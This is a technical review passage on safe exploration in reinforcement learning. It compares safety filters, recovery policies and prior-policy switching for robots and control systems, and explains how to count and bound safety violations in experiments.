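| Cube pushing | 0.55; 12.9% | 0.89; 6.2% | 0.77; 10.4% | 0.96; 1.6% | 0.16; 12.4% |
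| Driving | 0.73; 4.0% | 0.78; 5.4% | 0.74; 2.3% | 0.73; 1.3% | 0.80; 6.2% |

The original safety layer had fewer unsafe training steps than the original Recovery RL on three tasks and more on the other three. Recovery RL's clearest advantage was in cube pushing, where the safety layer was no safer than an unprotected agent. The Lagrangian method, which has no filter, was safer than both on four tasks. After training, between 2.6% and 18.8% of the safety layer's steps were still unsafe, compared with between 0.1% and 15.1% of Recovery RL's.

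Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety layer's failures to its linear approximation and to looking only one step ahead, and Recovery RL's failures to errors in the estimated risk. They also observe that the two policies in a recovery system can work against each other and leave the agent stuck near the boundary of the safe region.

Zhang and colleagues' setup put both the safety layer and Recovery RL at a disadvantage. Every safety signal was 0 or 1, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed the safety layer for quantities such as distance, which change before the limit is reached. The risk threshold was 0.1 for all six tasks, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues had tuned theirs for each task. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention a log of violations collected in advance, and Recovery RL had done much worse without one. They aimed for a safe final policy and explicitly didn't try to prevent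 every violation during training.

The winning method was the team's own, and on the point robot it earned only about half the return of the other methods in the table. The published figures for the unprotected quadrotor's unsafe share after training are also inconsistent, at 48.4% in one table and 24.2% in another. On cube pushing, the safety layer and the Lagrangian method have identical test violations and error margins, which suggests a copying mistake.

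The comparison is good evidence that the 2018 and 2020 methods do poorly without tuning or informative signals, but it provides little evidence about their successors. The three 2026 designs were tested on other tasks and against other baselines, none of which was the original safety layer or Recovery RL, so their results can't be placed in the table above.

### Searching near the proposed action before falling back

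A filter can try a small correction first and hand over control only if that fails. Oh and colleagues supply the check. Let Q(s, a) be the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible against the worst disturbance. Let V(s) be the highest such value over all actions. The filter accepts an action if

Q(s, a) ≥ β(V(s))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 that never exceeds its input. With β(V) = 0.8V, a state with V = 0.5 permits any action that keeps the future margin at 0.4 or more. As V shrinks towards zero, the permitted loss shrinks with it, so the filter slows the approach to the edge in the way a barrier function does. The safest action preserves the whole margin V and therefore always passes, so a solution exists everywhere in the safe set if Q is exact. The filter needs no equations for the dynamics, because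 Q already describes the consequences of each action.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, built this check into a filter for two four-legged robots that play against each other. Each robot tries to reach the opposite end of a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. At every control step:

1. The task policy proposes changes to the robot's 12 joint positions.
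2. The critic estimates the safety margin if the opponent responds in the most dangerous way.
3. If the estimate passes the check, the robot executes the proposal unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a nearby action that passes.
5. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy acts.

Wu and colleagues first trained the critic and the fallback policy against a simulated adversary that tried to cause failures. They then trained the task policy with the finished filter in its environment and kept the same filter for the matches. In simulation, their robot won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The policy with the next-best win rate, 56.0%, was trained in episodes that ended whenever a violation occurred.

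Adding the same filter to other policies only after training shows how much joint training contributed. A Lagrangian policy with the filter was slightly safer than the jointly trained robot (91.5%) but won only 44.6% of its games. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, the filter lowered the early-ending policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making the policy any safer.

On real hardware, the robot faced a human opponent in ten trials per role. It succeeded in seven trials in each role, with two violations as attacker and one as defender. Wu and colleagues also prove that perfect filters don't reduce the players' performance if both commit to safe play, which extends the single-agent theorem of Oh and colleagues. The learned filter is far from perfect, with a violation in one of every ten simulated games. All the learning took place in simulation, and the paper doesn't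 count violations during it, so the design hasn't yet been shown to protect a machine that is still learning.

### Learning the filter, critic and backup actor together

Searching for a better action at every step takes time, and the search becomes harder as the number of joints grows. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to output the corrected action directly. (This is a different team from the one behind SafeRL-Kit.) Their system learns three safety components alongside the task policy:

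- The safety critic estimates peak harm, the worst value that a harm measure will reach after a given action if the system then acts as safely as possible. A positive value means a violation, and its size shows how severe the violation is.
- The backup actor learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm. The critic's training uses its choices to estimate what could still happen at the next step.
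- The filter network takes the state and the proposed action μ, and adds a correction.

Training adjusts the filter so that its output a makes this sum small:

‖a − μ‖² + λ max( 0, Q(s, a) + δ )

Q is the critic's predicted harm, δ is a margin and λ is a weight that grows during training. This resembles the program with a slack variable, except that a learned critic replaces the linear model and a network learns to produce the solution in one pass.

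The formula still gives a useful answer when no action is acceptable. Call its best action a₁ and the action with the lowest predicted harm a₂. Since a₁ minimises the sum,

‖a₁ − μ‖² + λQ(s, a₁) ≤ ‖a₂ − μ‖² + λQ(s, a₂)

The first term can't be negative, so dropping it and dividing by λ gives

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) ≤ D²/λ

where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For a single action between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so a weight of 100 brings the predicted harm within 0.04 of the lowest possible. The real network adds its own training error to this. No separate recovery mode is necessary, because the same filter moves from small corrections to harm reduction as the situation gets worse.

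The first test used an object moving on a line, with a reward that draws it out of the permitted range. From starts where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations and a return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the best possible controller. Several changes to the training made the results worse. When the task policy trained without the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and the share of safe episodes to 97.5%. Without practice runs by the backup actor, only 83.9% of episodes were safe, probably because the critic had to evaluate actions it had no data on. With a quarter of the usual maximum weight λ, almost every episode was unsafe.

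In a simulated driving task, the filter network kept every test episode safe. A search over 1,025 sampled actions with the same critic kept 96.9% of episodes safe and took 18 times as long. A search that tries many actions is more likely to find one whose harm the critic underestimates, which may explain the lower safety rate.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of protected areas. With FAITH, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 walking episodes and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. A conventional barrier filter based on a much simpler model of the robot's movement reached 99.71% with practically the same return. When strong pushes made violations hard to avoid, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best barrier filter in 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH also earned less reward under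 these pushes, because the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

The team demonstrated both behaviours on a real humanoid but collected no safety statistics. They state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee. As in the football-like game, the published figures are for trained policies, and the critic learned partly from unsafe experience.

### Switching to a prior policy under a pessimistic cost estimate

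Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address the learning period itself. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy that is safe but overly cautious, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The designer also sets a budget d for the total discounted safety cost of an episode. At step t, the system executes the task policy's action if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

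and otherwise lets the prior policy act. Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. It adds a penalty wherever a group of learned dynamics models disagree.

Suppose the budget is 5, the episode has already cost 3, and γᵗ is 0.8. The models predict a further cost of 1.5, and their disagreement adds a penalty of 1.25. The total is 3 + 0.8 × 2.75 = 5.2, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. After more episodes, the models disagree less and the penalty falls to 0.5. The same action now gives 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the system accepts it. As the models improve, the system can accept more of the task policy's actions under the same budget.

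The task policy trains inside the learned model, where its mistakes cause no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the task policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the prior would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can earn a higher return itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also leads it to collect data that would let it act in more situations without a takeover.

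Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that:

- the prior policy is safe under every plausible model, and at least as safe from every state as the best policy that meets the budget;
- the dynamics are smooth, with known bounds, and the noise is Gaussian;
- the true dynamics lie within the models' stated uncertainty.

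A single episode can still exceed a budget on expected cost, so this one isn't enough where a collision must never happen. The practical version also uses neural networks, and nobody has verified these assumptions for them.

SOOPER's experiments nevertheless come closest to what safe exploration requires. It kept the average cost within the budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on, and on a cart-pole controlled from camera images. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five training runs, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

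The quality of the prior affects how fast the agent learns as well as how safe it is. In a navigation task where the goal was made smaller, a hand-written braking policy and a prior that could already reach the larger goal both satisfied the constraint, but the agent learned more slowly with the braking policy.

### The methods side by side

The costs and guarantees below refer to the learned versions that the experiments used.

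| | Safety layer | Learned recovery | Nearby search with fallback | FAITH | Switch to a prior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Signals and their limits | Which states are violations | A safety margin and a range of disturbances | A graded measure of harm | A cost, a budget and a safe prior policy |
| Data | Varied actions | A log with violations | Simulated play against an adversary | Safe and unsafe transitions | A simulator or log for the prior, then real episodes |
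| Look-ahead | One step | A few steps, set by discount and threshold | The whole future, as the critic estimates it | The whole future, discounted | The rest of the episode, discounted |
| Change to the action | Smallest that meets the modelled limit | Complete replacement | Small if the search succeeds, otherwise complete | Usually small, large if harm is unavoidable | Complete replacement |
| Computing at each step | One formula | One or two extra networks, or about 2,000 planned sequences | Several gradient steps | One extra network | A cost estimate and sometimes the prior policy |
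| Guarantee | None without a bounded model error and an invariant set | None in the original | None with a learned critic | None | Expected cost within budget, under the proof's assumptions |
| Typical failure | Momentum, corners, weak learning signal | Late warning or failed recovery | Errors in the critic or the fallback | Too small a weight, unfamiliar actions | Unsafe prior or overconfident models |

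Computing time rarely determines which method to choose. In SafeRL-Kit, choosing an action took 0.5 milliseconds without protection, 0.6 with Recovery RL, 0.8 with the safety layer and 2.5 with the 20-step search of the Unrolling Safety Layer. Even the slowest could choose 400 actions a second. Planning over camera images and training the critics and models take more computing time.

### Choosing for a cooling plant

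Suppose a datacentre controller adjusts fan speed and water flow every 30 seconds to reduce energy use while keeping server racks below 27 °C. A safety layer is the natural first choice because thermometers measure the rack temperature directly and it responds smoothly to small changes in the controls. The layer would use a stricter limit of 26 °C, and its optimization problem would include a term for heating that happens regardless of the action and constraints for the actuator ranges.

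Suppose a rack is at 25.8 °C and will warm by 0.35 °C in the next step if the settings stay the same. One unit more fan speed would cool it by 1 °C, and one unit more water flow by 2 °C, so g = (−1, −2). Each setting can change by at most 0.2 per step. To save energy, the task policy's action is (−0.1, 0), which slows the fan and leaves the water flow unchanged. The predicted temperature is 25.8 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 26.25 °C, which is 0.25 °C over the layer's limit of 26 °C. The squared length of g is 5, so λ = 0.25/5 = 0.05 and the executed action is (−0.05, 0.1). The fan still slows by half the original amount, the water flow rises, and the predicted temperature is exactly 26 °C.

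A recovery policy would probably turn up both, which wastes energy, and training its critic would require overheating the racks. The plant's existing cautious controller is still useful as a fallback at steps where the program has no solution.

There is little direct evidence to guide this choice. Lu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cooling unit, and Markgraf and colleagues used projection on a simulated building with a heat pump, but nobody has compared projection with learned recovery on a working plant. The operators should therefore run a few tests before choosing an approach.

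They can change the water flow slightly and time the response. If the racks take four minutes to react, the effect arrives eight steps late. The one-step sensitivity is then close to zero and the layer can't help, so a predictive filter that plans well beyond eight steps would be better. They should also vary the fan and the water separately, within safe limits, and compare the model's predictions with the measurements. The layer would be less suitable if the errors regularly approach the 1 °C margin, or if the compressor only switches on and off, since the compressor's effect wouldn't be smooth. If the operators care more about total time above a recommended temperature than about a strict limit, they could use SOOPER with the cautious controller as its prior policy, because SOOPER's budget would match that priority.

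### Choosing for an arm that works from camera images

Learned recovery is the better starting point for an arm that moves glasses between crowded shelves and sees them only through a camera. The designer can label a fallen glass but can't reliably measure how close one is to falling. Contact is abrupt, and a glass may not tip until several steps after a nudge. People can create the log by gently tipping plastic cups, and can also demonstrate how to back away from near-failures, as Shithil and Liu did. A trigger for unfamiliar actions is worth adding because the log won't contain every arrangement of glasses.

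The arm's joint angles and speeds are known exactly, so a hand-written projection like the one by Pham and colleagues can enforce their limits. That projection should come after the choice between the task policy and the recovery policy, because a recovery action can also exceed a joint limit. The safety critic should then train on the action the arm executes.

The newer designs offer less direct support for this case. Wu and colleagues gave their filter measured positions and left visual feedback to future work. FAITH used distance readings from a laser scanner. SOOPER learned from images, but on a cart-pole, where nothing can topple.

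The most informative test is whether recovery works from the states in which the task policy triggers it. Daneshmand and colleagues replayed their recovery policy from every logged state that had triggered it and counted how often the simulated robot avoided a fall. On the four-legged Ant, it succeeded from 91.3% of the triggering states that SafeExplorer's task policy had reached. The same recovery policy succeeded from 70.4% of those reached by a variant that imitated failed recoveries as well as successful ones. Testing from random positions would not have shown this difference, because it came from the different states in which the two task policies triggered recovery.

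An arm that triggers 20 recoveries a day would break about six glasses a day at a 70% success rate and about two at 91%. If most replays fail even when recovery starts much earlier, the designer should look for a safe prior policy instead, perhaps one from a simulator or from slow human demonstrations. If just stopping the arm works as often as the learned recovery, the designer should use a stop instead, because it is easier to check.

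Better sensing could reverse the choice. Suppose a tracking system measures the gap between the gripper and every glass to within 2 millimetres, and no glass falls in tests while the gap stays above 10 millimetres. The gap is then a safety signal that changes smoothly as the arm moves, and projection can enforce a minimum gap of 12 millimetres. Learned recovery would still be necessary when the arm has to touch a glass to pick it up.

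## Testing whether exploration was safe

For any mechanism, a claim that the agent explored safely depends on what the experimenters counted as a violation and when they started counting. A reviewer should check both before looking at any score.

### What a benchmark counts

Safety-Gymnasium, the simulated test suite that Oh and colleagues used, returns a cost at every step, separate from the reward. The sample code in its *Basic Usage* sets up a separate episode total for each. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, judge a policy by whether its expected cost stays within a limit, which still permits some collisions.

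The cost of a violation depends on the object. Safety-Gymnasium documents the rules for fixed objects, its *FreeGeom* documentation covers movable objects, and its *Safe Velocity* documentation covers speed limits.

| Object or limit | Documented cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard (an area the robot can drive through) | A weight × (radius − distance from the centre) |
| Pillar | A fixed amount on contact |
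| Boundary in the Circle tasks | 1 for crossing it outwards |
| Speed limit | 1 for each step above the limit |
| Vase, Goal level 1 | None |
| Vase, Goal level 2 | A charge for contact, and another if the vase moves fast enough |

With a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.2, a robot 0.15 from the centre of a hazard incurs a cost of 0.05 per step, while a robot at the centre incurs 0.2. Four steps near the edge therefore add as much cost as one at the centre. The speed cost is the same whether a robot is slightly over the limit or at double the limit. Before comparing hazard totals, a reviewer should check whether the version in use keeps the graded cost or records only 0 or 1.

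Some tasks also assign no cost to a collision that others penalize. In level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, for example, the robot can hit the only vase without incurring a cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that cost scales depend on the task, so totals from different tasks can't be added or compared.

The number of collisions an agent can have in an episode also depends on the rules for ending it. According to MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a crash with another vehicle in this city simulator incurs a cost of 1 and the episode continues. MetaDrive, an earlier driving simulator, ends the episode at a collision, so an agent can have at most one per episode.

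A total cost of 20 may come from twenty brief violations or from one that lasts twenty steps, and the damage could be very different. MASA's *Cost Function*, which documents a software library for safe reinforcement learning, separates the cost of a step from constraints judged over a whole trajectory. Experimenters can make the same distinction by reporting the number of episodes with a violation, the number of separate violations, the length of the longest and the severity of the worst.

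### Counting from the first collision

The count of unsafe events should start with the first data collected for the system. In Navigation 1, Recovery RL almost never violated a constraint while learning the task, but 455 of the 8,000 transitions in its pre-training log contain a violating state. On the real USB task, Shithil and Liu report an average of 15 unsafe events per training session with SEVI. That average excludes the 50 failed trial runs they used, along with 50 successful ones, to set the thresholds beforehand.

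Tuning adds violations too. Oh and colleagues ran their value-based filter with several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. Collisions under the rejected thresholds are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they could cause damage. Choosing the best result also makes the published violation count slightly too low, which new runs with the threshold fixed in advance would correct.

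Safety violations don't all do the same harm, so a single total would be misleading. A useful report counts simulated, deliberate gentle, and uncontrolled violations separately for each stage, from data collection to final testing.

The length of training matters when comparing methods. Oh and colleagues count violations over the same number of steps for every method, which is fair but misses any violations a slow learner makes later. Constrained Policy Optimization took much longer to converge than the others, so they also marked its total at convergence. Both numbers are useful because an agent with few collisions per step may still have more in total by the time it can do the task.

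### Why the ratio of successes to violations misleads

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. An agent with 99 successes and no violations scores 100 (100/1), and so does an agent with 999 successes and 9 violations (1,000/10). Someone with a single fragile robot would strongly prefer the first agent, though.

The ratio also depends on how long the run lasts. An agent with no violations scores 100 after 99 successes and 1,000 after 999, although it is no safer. Its first violation then cuts the score to 500. These sudden drops give Thananjeyan and colleagues' graphs a sawtooth shape. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 50 successes and 50 violations.

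Averaging over training runs makes this worse because one lucky run can dominate the average. Suppose two runs each have 99 successes, one with no violations and the other with 9. Their ratios are 100 and 10, which average 55, but pooling the counts gives 199/10, or about 20.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also publish the two counts separately in their supplement, and those are the figures to read first. Their reward curves should be read alongside the counts because they leave out results where a violation occurred, and so show only how well each method does the task when there is no violation. For the surgical robot, some of the curves are based on only one of the three runs.

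### What zero violations proves

Suppose every episode has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

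After 1,000 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that runs 1,000 episodes a week would have about three violations a week. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes. A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

Published evaluations are often much smaller. One table in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, from another library of safe-learning methods, averages 10 evaluation runs over several random seeds. That may be enough to compare returns, but ten clean episodes would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. (For such a small n, the exact equation is better than 3/n.)

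Training episodes don't meet the assumptions behind the bound. Each update changes the policy and therefore the probability of a violation, and what happens in one episode affects which policy runs in the next. Suppose an agent is perfectly safe for 990 episodes, then starts taking a shortcut that causes a violation in 20% of episodes. It still has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation. At best, such a record bounds the average risk of the policies that ran during training.

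Experimenters can get a valid bound for the final system by freezing the task policy, the filter and the thresholds, then running new episodes with independently drawn starting states. For a bound on the training process, they have to treat each complete training run as a single trial. Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations with their safety layer in ten runs per task, but violations could still occur in up to 26% of training runs on any one task. Oh and colleagues' simulation-based filter had five clean runs per task, which gives a bound of 45%, and the filter's design is better evidence of its safety than those runs are.

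### Checking the safety critic near the boundary

A safety critic is calibrated if its estimates match what happens on average. An evaluator can test this by freezing the system and running new episodes. For every executed action, the evaluator records the critic's estimate and the outcome, which is γᵏ if a violation follows k steps later and 0 if none does. The evaluator then groups the actions by estimate and compares the average estimate with the average outcome in each group.

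Suppose γ is 0.8, the risk threshold is 0.3, and the critic estimates the risk of 100 actions at about 0.25 each. If 75 of them lead to a violation three steps later, the average discounted outcome is 0.75 × 0.8³, or about 0.38. The critic underestimates the risk, so the filter accepts actions it should reject.

This log contains only the actions that the filter accepted and the recovery actions, so experimenters can use it to find missed dangers but not false alarms. In a simulator, they can check for false alarms by occasionally executing a refused action and then letting the filter work normally again. They can compare the result directly with the critic's estimate, which also assumes that the filter operates after the first action.

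A critic's average error over all states can be small even when it badly underestimates the risk of dangerous actions. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 test actions are far from any obstacle, with a true risk and an estimate of zero. The other 100 are close to a wall, with a true risk of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.1. The average error is only 0.005, although the critic underestimates the risk of every dangerous action by 0.5. Experimenters should therefore report the error for actions near the boundary separately, and select those actions by a physical measure, such as the distance left after full braking. Selecting them by estimated risk would leave out dangerous actions that the critic rated as low-risk.

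Shithil and Liu's results show this gap on a real robot. They tested SEVI's critic on the USB task in familiar conditions, then with distracting objects and different cable layouts. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies, rose only from 0.07 to 0.09. But its detection rate for unsafe trajectories fell from 82% to 57%, although it still recognised 91% of the safe ones.

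They also varied both thresholds by 20%, which changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task. For safe exploration, the change in unsafe events matters more.

### Starting where recovery starts

Replaying a recovery policy from the states that triggered it takes some care. In a simulator, the procedure is:

1. Save the complete state, including speeds, whenever the filter starts a recovery.
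2. Choose one saved state from each episode, because several from the same episode may be nearly identical.
3. Restart from each state many times with different disturbances, and let the recovery policy act.
4. Return control to the task policy under the normal rule and continue for a while, so that a recovery followed by an immediate crash doesn't count as a success.
5. Repeat the test with a simple stop, with a strong planner, and from a few steps before the takeover.

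Comparing these results shows whether failures come from weak recoveries or late warnings. If recovery succeeds from all 300 chosen states and the states are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

Experimenters need to repeat the test whenever the task policy changes, because a new policy reaches different states, as SafeExplorer's replays on Ant showed. On a real machine, they can test only states they can set up at low speed or with harmless props.

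### Logging how often and how much the filter intervenes

At every step, experimenters should log the proposed action, the executed action, the estimated risk or predicted signals, and the reason for any change to the action. They can then calculate the share of steps with an intervention, the number and length of recoveries, and the typical and largest corrections.

The intervention rate alone doesn't show how often control switches. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a rate of 5% could be a single recovery of 50 steps or 50 takeovers of one step each. In the second case, control switches rapidly, which can wear out a motor and interrupt the task.

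A falling intervention rate is also ambiguous, because the task policy may have learned to avoid danger or the critic may have learned to underestimate it. If a saved copy of the earlier critic would reject many more of the latest proposals than the current critic does, the critic has changed, and the calibration test can show which version is right. In one representative USB session, SEVI's intervention rate fell as the success rate rose to 84% after 175 minutes. The small number of unsafe events in those experiments suggests the task policy had improved.

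### Switching the filter off in simulation

Running the trained task policy with and without its filter, from the same starting states and under the same disturbances, shows how much the policy depends on corrections. Experimenters should compare both violations and returns. They should run this test in a simulator, because without the filter nothing corrects the policy's mistakes.

If there are many violations without the filter, the complete system can still be safe while the filter is in use, but a filter failure would be dangerous. If the return rises without the filter and violations don't, the filter is probably too strict. Few violations without the filter are encouraging, but they don't justify removing it from a real machine, because the simulator may be wrong and the 3/n bound still applies.

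The filter can keep running during this test without changing any actions. If a crash occurs without an earlier alarm, the filter would have missed that danger in normal use.

### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent switching | The task policy repeats refused actions, or recovery returns control too close to the boundary | Proposals just before and after each takeover |
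| Stalled return | The learner stores the wrong action, many proposals lead to the same executed action, or the filter is too strict | Stored actions, then the return with a looser filter in simulation |
| Violations during recovery | A late warning, a weak recovery policy or unfamiliar states | Replays from the trigger states and from a few steps earlier |
| Rising corrections | The task policy drifts further past the limit, it has reached new states, or the machine has changed | Predicted signals against measured ones |

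If the return stalls, the quickest thing to check is whether the stored actions are the ones the task policy proposed or the ones that were executed. Recovery RL rarely succeeded at the Object Extraction task when Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions instead of proposed ones. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this problem.
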